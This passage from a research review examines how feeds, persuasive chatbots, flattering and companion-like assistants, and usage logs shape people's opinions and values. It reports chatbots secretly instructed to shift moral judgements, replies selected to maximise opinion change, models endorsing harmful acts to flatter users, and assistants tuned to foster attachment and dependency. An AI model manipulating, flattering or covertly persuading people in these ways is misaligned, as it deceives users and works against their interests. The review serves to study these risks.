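None of this shows that feeds change people's values. Opinions about a war or a prosecution can depend on what someone has recently read, and may change again with the next news. Policy priorities are closer to values, but they too can shift while values stay the same. A woman who sees more posts about crime may rank it as a more urgent problem because she believes there is more of it, while caring about safety as much as before. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), similarly interprets the result on X as a shift in specific attitudes without a change in people's underlying political identity. Partisanship stayed stable in the experiment, which supports this reading. But identities and values may respond to the same pressure too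 slowly for a seven-week experiment to detect.

The experiments provide even less evidence about how long changes in opinion last. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people while they were still on their assigned feeds, as did Nyhan and colleagues. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people a day after treatment ended. A survey a few months later would be cheap compared with the rest of the work and would show whether the new opinions had lasted, though not how growing up with such a feed affects people.

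Experiments that randomly assign individuals to feeds can also miss effects on a whole population, because both groups live in the same society. Suppose a feed rewards politicians for harsher language, and everyone then hears that language on television. Both groups are affected, so comparing them doesn't reveal the effect. Iyer notes a smaller version of this problem in the Meta experiments, where people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic. They also spent some of the time they had saved on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own algorithms. Whether small effects add up across people is a separate question.

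### Did the feed gain from changing people?

An effect on opinions does not show that the system had an influence incentive. X's algorithm favoured posts that draw reactions, and the posts it showed averaged nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, such posts happened to be somewhat more conservative. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of competition for attention. The preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, are another possible explanation, though Gauthier and colleagues cite research that found the algorithm favoured right-wing content years before he bought the company.

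The feed would have an incentive to move people to the right only if the shift itself made them use X more. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but a more entertaining feed would do that without changing anyone's mind.

The re-ranking experiment offers a better clue. Adding or removing hostile posts changed how people felt about the other party, but did not significantly change how often they visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reshared posts. Hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than other political posts. So over one week, making people more hostile brought no obvious gain in engagement. Piccardi and colleagues could have missed a modest gain, however, because reshares were rare and varied a lot between people. They also could not have detected a gain that took months to appear, like the one the simulated recommenders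 learned to optimize for.

Researchers could test for such a gain directly by shifting one group's opinions with an altered feed and then returning everyone to the same feed. They would then check whether the people whose opinions had shifted clicked more than the rest.

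## Experiments on persuasion and advice by chatbots

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can argue with people and answer their objections. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a few minutes of conversation can change people's moral outlook, and their results seem to conflict. In one, changes in moral judgement lasted at least two weeks. In the other, Rahman and colleagues' experiment on value priorities, the change had largely disappeared by the next task.

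### Steering moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight short descriptions of misconduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After rating an act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts a third time.

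For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act with the participant and had secret instructions to change their rating. If the participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot steered towards leniency, for example by bringing up the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, it steered towards strictness, for example by bringing up harm that the wrongdoer should have foreseen. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, the chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

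| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot steered towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot steered towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the steering chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people were unaware of the influence, though it is only indirect evidence.

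### Would the ratings have changed anyway?

These results are hard to interpret because the chatbot always tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. People's ratings of the same act vary a little from day to day. Someone whose usual answer is 6 might say 7 in the laboratory, and two weeks later she will probably be back near 6. This is called regression to the mean: unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more typical ones. Here it would look exactly like successful persuasion. The average first rating was about 6, so low ratings were unusual and should regress the most. They did change the most.

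The stable average for the unrelated chats does not rule this out, because it combines acts with high and low first ratings, whose drifts in opposite directions largely cancel. The same problem affects the paper's overall index of persuasion, which counts any change in the chatbot's direction as positive for acts the chatbot discussed, but counts rises as positive and falls as negative for the other acts. Even so, the difference between the two conditions was only barely significant at two weeks (p = 0.043), after the researchers removed two outliers.

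Teng and colleagues reply to this objection in their supplement by splitting the control acts into those participants initially rated above 5 and those initially rated below 5. Immediately after the chat, ratings had not changed significantly for either group of control acts, but they had for the discussed acts. This is reasonable evidence that the immediate effect was more than regression, although the difference for leniency was again only narrowly significant (p = 0.045).

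The reply is much weaker for the two-week result, because it compares the ratings just after the chat with those at follow-up. Over that period, control ratings that had started high fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered barely changed. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but their check could give the same result even if the chatbot had no lasting effect. Suppose both sets of ratings start at 7.5, the chatbot lowers one set to 7.0 within five minutes, and both sets average 6.9 two weeks later. To show a lasting effect, they would need to show that ratings of the discussed acts moved further between the first rating and the last than ratings of control acts that started equally high. They do not report this comparison. For strictness, even the comparison they do report was not significant.

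The effect sizes are also unreliable. The abstract puts the largest two-week effect at d = 2.069, where d measures change in standard deviations, but the main text gives 2.269. Both are enormous for a five-minute chat. With the paper's own figures, the usual formula (the average change divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of ratings) gives about 0.95 for strictness, both right after the chat and two weeks later, and 0.6 to 0.7 for leniency. These effects are still large, but they give little support to the abstract's statement that the influence grew over time. The researchers' own tests found no significant difference between the ratings right after the chat and two weeks later.

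With so few participants, even the corrected figures could be far from the true effect, especially for strictness, where the figure is based on only 26 people. The immediate change also may not all have come from the chatbot's steering. Thinking about the teacher with the ruler for five minutes might soften an extreme rating by itself, and people who talked about cats instead didn't spend that time thinking about the act. A better comparison would be a chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side.

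### A thinking partner that takes no side

Rahman and colleagues came closer to this. Some participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot that had no position to defend, while a comparison group read AI-written text about the same dilemma. All three dilemmas set personal values, such as achievement, against social ones, such as loyalty to family. The main score was the difference between participants' average ratings of the two kinds of values. Participants rated a new set of portraits each time, so they could not simply repeat their earlier answers.

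The shift went in much the same direction for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the differences in its size were small enough to be due to chance. Participants' reported concern for others fell only slightly, by at most 0.2 points before the adjustment for each person's average rating, while their adjusted score for self-enhancement rose by more than half a point compared with the readers'. How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved.

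By the third dilemma, the personal-focus scores of people who had chatted had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the readers' scores had risen by 0.11. The readers' increase accounts for about a third of the narrowing between the groups, and may have happened because the dilemmas themselves encouraged people to think about personal goals. Conversations took 3.7 minutes longer than reading, so extra time spent thinking may explain some of the original shift.

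### Why the two results can both hold

A conversation about a job offer can make someone think more about career success for a while without giving her any new reason to value it. Rahman and colleagues explain their result this way, citing evidence that recently activated ideas influence judgement less as time passes. The chatbot in Hong Kong, by contrast, tried to give participants reasons. If it led a participant to consider that the manager was under pressure to promote his relative, that thought would be just as relevant to the manager's case two weeks later.

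Such a thought can change a participant's verdict without changing their values, since they might care about fairness as much as ever and still judge this manager less harshly. The results from Hong Kong fit this interpretation, because the same people often became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. A general change in their moral standards would be more likely to move related judgements in a consistent direction. Their views on punishment also changed much less reliably. There was a small overall effect right after the chat, but it had disappeared two weeks later. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate kind of judgement and that the chatbot did not target it. That is fair, but the result also suggests that the influence did not spread far beyond the question under discussion.

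The follow-up tests differed too. In Hong Kong, participants rated the same eight acts again, so they could rely on the chatbot's points or their memory of their last answer. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new portraits, so the influence had to carry over to a different situation. Teng and colleagues might have found no change if they had asked about a new case of favouritism. If Rahman and colleagues had later returned to the dilemma that participants had discussed, the conversation might still have influenced people's advice about it.

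### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Much larger experiments have measured how chatbots change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from UK adults who talked with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues, and they rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

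The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what added to this effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

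The second of these changes is the closest these experiments come to rewarding a system for changing people. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Optimizing for changed opinions therefore works on real people and doesn't require an especially powerful model. The method also made the open models' claims slightly less accurate.

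Facts and evidence, or at least the appearance of them, were central to persuasion. Chatbots that made more checkable claims persuaded people more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional change. Moral reframing, in which the persuader appeals to values that the listener already holds, did worse than a bare instruction to be persuasive. Telling models to provide information also made some of them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims did not seem to increase persuasion, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

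AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that chatbots also relied on factual claims in an experiment on voters by Lin and colleagues (2025). David Rand, a senior author of both papers, adds that a chatbot can mislead with accurate claims by leaving others out. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the voters knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects could differ in a real campaign.

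By 2026, chatbots could out-persuade experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models against people including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Coaching against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no relation to the proportion of the partner's claims that were false.

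*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are less persuaded by a chatbot when they think it is politically biased. The stronger of the study's two treatments also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

### Influence through a person's own words

A warning of this kind may help less when the AI is assisting with a task. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Their text leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they reported afterwards. According to Rahman and colleagues, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found that most people did not notice such influence and that warning them did not reduce it. An interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did when shown as fixed text.

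One possible reason is that people partly infer their opinions from what they do, including what they write. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence in favour of a policy may later remember the argument as her own. Rahman and colleagues found signs of a similar process. Participants' advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But participants who borrowed more did not show larger changes in their values, so borrowing may not have caused the shift.

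Writing assistants could matter more than political chatbots because people can receive slanted suggestions during ordinary work, without seeking a debate or spending nine minutes in one. But these experiments measured attitudes to particular issues, not values.

### How long the effects last

The best-known evidence of lasting influence concerns conspiracy theories. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they held by 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) recount in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. A later correction reversed this effect, and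 instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a conversation could increase intellectual humility, a general readiness to accept that one might be wrong. The paper reports an increase of about 0.4 standard deviations among 400 participants, with no detectable decline after two weeks.

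| Experiment | What changed | Time until follow-up | How much remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | Minutes | Almost nothing |
| Teng and colleagues | Verdicts on particular acts | Two weeks | All of it, but possibly because of regression to the mean |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | Two weeks | All of it |
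| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Political opinions | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) | Conspiracy beliefs | Two months | An average reduction of 20% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Political opinions | Five to ten months | About 14% |

The last of these follow-ups is the most informative because it is the longest and includes human persuaders. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the debating and canvassing experiments rated the same issues again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but it gives no sign that opinions changed by an AI fade faster than opinions changed by a person.

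The influence on behaviour did not last. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while one with a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence. When the researchers offered them another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

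Changes in political opinion seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. About 14% of the effect remained after ten months, whereas practically nothing would have remained if it had shrunk by 60% every month. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month results come from different models and issues. Changes in belief about a conspiracy theory may last longer because a good refutation remains relevant, while voters keep hearing new arguments from both sides.

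### Values, and the beliefs they act on

Most of these experiments are about beliefs, or opinions that depend on beliefs. Like posts about crime in a feed, claims that longer prison sentences reduce crime can change people's opinions without making them value safety more. In the political experiments, factual claims worked better than moral reframing, which suggests that much of the persuasion happened this way. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments mainly measured people's opinions on an issue, not how they ranked their values. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that a long list of claims may persuade people simply by making a case look strong.

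People's values can also limit a chatbot's influence. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided how to change US defence spending with help from a chatbot. Chatbots that framed the choice in terms of particular values changed people's decisions more than a neutral one did. But when the framing clashed with participants' own values, some became more committed to their original choice. These participants' values seem to have determined how they responded to the chatbot, rather than being changed by it.

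Correcting the facts can reverse a change that rests on a false belief, as it did in the conspiracy experiment, but it cannot restore a lost value. But beliefs can gradually affect values too. Someone who comes to believe that most people cheat may eventually care less about being honest.

The result on intellectual humility shows that a general disposition can change for at least two weeks, and the effect of the older value-change exercise that Rahman and colleagues cite lasted four weeks. A chatbot that deliberately targets people's values may therefore be able to change them. But of the chatbot experiments described here, only Rahman and colleagues' measured how people rank their values in general, and the change it found was temporary.

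All these results also come from very little exposure compared with years of using an assistant. If every conversation left the same small lasting effect and these effects added up, ten conversations like those in the 2026 debating experiment could move an opinion by 19 points. Later conversations could also have less effect than earlier ones, or the effects could cancel out if different chatbots argued for different sides. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset that could help answer this, in which people discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same language model over four weeks. Testing for lasting changes in values would take longer. Researchers could have one chatbot repeatedly steer people on questions of fairness while another discussed the same cases without taking a side, then give everyone new dilemmas and a full values questionnaire several months later.

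## Trials of flattering and companionable assistants

An assistant can influence people without arguing for anything. Training on short-term approval tends to reward agreement and warmth, so researchers have tested how it affects people when an assistant takes their side or acts like a friend.

### One flattering answer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by measuring how often 11 leading models approve of what users have done or plan to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all the chosen posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful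 or dishonest acts. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was okay to hang their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of trash cans unfortunate.

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and models about 87%. These rates count only answers that clearly took a side, which the median model gave to 885 of the 3,027 requests.

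The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in eight rounds of chat with a model that took one of these stances. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing. The table shows the effect of flattering replies relative to critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

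| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

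Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher. They trusted the flattering model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it, and they often described it as objective or fair. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. A developer choosing between the two models by ratings would therefore pick the flattering one, even though it left people less willing to apologize.

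### What the flattery was compared with

In a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objects to the human baseline in the 49% comparison. Meng argues that popular forum comments may not resemble how people respond to one another in real life, where they flatter too, and that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single baseline is perfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online raters. It is still unknown whether friends would have agreed with the writer as often as the models did.

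This dispute does not affect the three experiments, which compared AI replies with each other. Their main weakness is that they compared flattery only with criticism and had no neutral reply, so flattery could have made people more self-righteous, criticism could have made them humbler, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral reply because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

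*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on which Cheng also worked, offers a partial check. It compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, whose replies went through a second step that removed approving language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Both results can be right, because blaming someone else is not quite the opposite of being willing to apologize. But the later result makes it more likely that criticism produced a good part of the original effect.

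Researchers also disagree about what sycophancy is. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts. Although 94% of them called sycophancy a significant problem, they differed widely over which behaviours count. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give in to mistaken corrections, but as the least sycophantic on a test of social flattery.

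Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) that separated the effects of validating language from those of one-sided facts. Validation mainly made people enjoy the conversation more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. If this holds generally, training on user ratings would reinforce validation more than the part of sycophancy that changes people's opinions.

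### Four weeks with a companionable model

A single conversation cannot show whether people tire of an assistant's trait or come to depend on it. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how strongly its behavior encouraged a relationship.

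They did this by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activity while it processed text. They had trained the vector on pairs of replies so that adding it made friend-like replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. A multiplier, λ, set the strength. At λ = 1 the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Each participant had one of five settings, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. In tests, the vector kept working when simulated users asked the model to change its manner, but a written instruction did not.

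Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and gave half of them a model with a memory of past conversations. The model was more sycophantic at friendlier settings. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The results therefore reflect a mixture of companionship and flattery.

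The table compares relationship-seeking settings (λ above 0) with relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). Most measures are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Lead of relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points |
| How helpful, average over the month | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points |
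| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | 4.9 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagingness shrank as their ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation and the cooler versions' ratings rose by 0.19. The increased interest in AI companionship also seems to have required repeated sessions. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had just one session with the AI, and a month later the friendlier settings had made no significant difference to their intentions.

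### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish the pleasure of an experience, or "liking", from the motivation to seek it out, or "wanting". The two usually go together, but in addiction wanting can continue without liking. A gambler, for example, may feel driven to play long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the AI. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week that their conversations had finished.

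On average, people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging as the month went on, but their sadness at the end of each week grew. This sadness grew by about 1.9 points a week among users of every version, and slightly faster for the more relationship-seeking versions. Excitement can fade in a healthy attachment, as in a long marriage, but Kirk and colleagues argue that a healthy attachment should also bring growing closeness, and their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed.

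The pattern was not universal. Over the month, 45% of people came to like and want the AI more, 18% to like and want it less, and 14% to like it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. About one additional person showed this combination for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the comparison was between relationship-seeking AI on personal topics and relationship-avoiding AI on politics, it was one additional person for every 11.

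The measure of wanting is flawed because the same question came to mean something different during the study. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI permanently rather than temporarily. Someone whose enjoyment had fallen slightly could therefore be placed in the dependency group because the study was ending. Comparisons between versions are more reliable, since everyone faced the same ending, but those differences were small and only modestly significant.

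To test behaviour as well, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay, or leave at once. Forty-four percent said goodbye. They had reported much more sadness than those who left at once (66 points against 36), so the sadness ratings did correspond to behaviour. But the relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest one.

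### How much friendliness people want

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate treatment strength, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy displays of emotion from a machine put people off.

They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and newer models scored higher. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, between ordinary Llama and the peak in ratings. A developer who kept adding warmth while ratings improved would stop near that peak, before reaching the off-putting extreme. In this trial, people also became most attached near the peak, so training on ratings could maximize attachment even if nobody intended to reward it.

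### What an early rating misses

Developers usually collect ratings of single answers or short conversations. The companionable versions' lead in ratings was nearly three times as large after the first conversation as it was a month later, so the timing of the ratings could change which model a developer chooses. Suppose a less friendly model gave more accurate answers, and users valued this accuracy at 6 points throughout the month. The friendlier model would lead by 11 points to 6 after the first conversation but trail by 4 points to 6 after twenty.

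It is less clear that people tire of agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks. The study had 1,364 participants, including a group that used no AI. Most ratings stayed flat or fell slightly, but people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic version and, more gradually, by the neutral one. Collecting ratings later might therefore correct for the novelty of a friendly manner but still reward flattery. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than people who chose another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

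Measuring whether users return would create a different problem, because it would reflect how much people want the assistant as well as how much they like it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time but still came away more interested in AI companionship. A company that rewarded its model for keeping users might also reward it for increasing that interest. Waiting longer before measuring removes the effect of novelty but, as with feeds, gives the model more time to change what people want.

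Neither kind of score would show whether people were better off. Conversations with relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood slightly more, but this benefit faded over the month and did not lead to better psychosocial health. The researchers measured psychosocial health with standard questions about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues think the personal conversations more likely failed to provide a benefit than caused harm.

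### Two weeks without an assistant

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how using an assistant at all affects someone's social life, which a comparison of AI styles cannot show. The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Few participants were looking for company, since 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

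Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person of median loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the experiment, when participants could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The fourteen-day group also saw people in person more often and felt more socially supported. The paper's abstract reports that this group spent more time socializing. That difference grew over the two weeks, but on average it was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The group's emotional state and general well-being did not detectably improve.

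Asking other people for help may explain part of the fall in loneliness. In about 8% of written comments, participants described turning to others for something they would normally get from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. The fall was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent on it each day.

Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have made an effort to see people. They could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the one-day group. This may be why 86% of them completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Adjusting for dropouts gave similar results. Because everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, the experiment probably missed the people most attached to AI.

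It measured habits and feelings, not values. A woman who asks her brother for a recipe because ChatGPT is blocked may value her family just as much as before. Its results also don't conflict with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found no effect on social health. Users of the warm and cold versions in that trial spent similar amounts of time with AI, and an assistant may replace some human contact just by being useful, however it talks.

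### Appetites, intentions and values

Wanting more of something is a preference shift, but not necessarily a corruption of values. Someone who takes up swimming may want to swim more often, enjoy each swim a little less as the novelty fades, and miss it on holiday. A lonely person who discovers that an AI can be decent company may have learned something useful. The lack of any measured health benefit is evidence against this interpretation, but four weeks without a benefit is not evidence of harm, and people can reasonably spend time on things that do not improve their health.

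People may also not act on their stated intentions. Kirk and colleagues did not report whether people who expected to seek AI companionship later did so. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologize, not whether anyone apologized in their real conflict. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that self-reports can differ from behavior. Two weeks after it ended, the fourteen-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups.

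None of these trials measured how people rank their values. The closest measure is intellectual humility, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in it between people who used a sycophantic AI for three weeks and people who used a neutral one. The sycophantic AI's users also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person than the neutral AI's users did. If flattery gradually makes people more arrogant, three weeks was too short to show it.

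People's views of their relationships did change. Those who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. They also came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for personal advice. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that being understood by a friend, relative or partner would take more effort.

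This could affect values indirectly. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that friends and family can correct a judgement that flattery has distorted, so an assistant that makes those conversations less appealing would weaken a check on its own influence. Someone could also come to think that a good friend never needs an explanation, which would be closer to a change in her values than a wish for more chats would be. To test either possibility, researchers would need to follow people for much longer and record whom they consult about difficult decisions, how often those advisers disagree with them, and what they come to expect of a friend.

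## Records of how people use deployed assistants

In trials, researchers choose the assistant and often the topic. Records of ordinary use show what people ask for when nobody has set them a task. In *Who's in Charge?*, the first large-scale study of its kind, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on its consumer website during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

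### Rating conversations that nobody read

To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the original set. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then followed detailed written instructions to rate each conversation from "none" to "severe" for each risk. It also described what happened in the conversations. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group for the researchers.

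To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations that users had shared as feedback. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough to show broad patterns, but it is weak evidence of how accurately Opus rates rare cases. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the cases counted in even the most common severe category. Fifty conversations are far too few to detect an error rate that low, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

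Anthropic's role is another reason for caution. Sharma, who led the project and ran all the analysis, worked there, as did McCain, but the other two authors did not. The results are unflattering to Claude, and the researchers published their instructions so that others could apply them to other assistants. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same conversations. This problem is general because, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, the companies that run chatbots own most of the records.

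### The forest example

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the three risks with someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by leading her to think that the area is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there.

Alternatively, she might know exactly what the forest contains, but the assistant might pressure her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should override environmental protection. If her own values would have led her to the opposite view, this value judgement is inauthentic. The judgement would be just as inauthentic if she cared more about jobs and the assistant pressured her into putting the forest first.

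She might also get the facts right and keep her own values, but ask the assistant to draft a public comment because she is short of time. If she submits the comment and it doesn't express her position, her action doesn't match her values.

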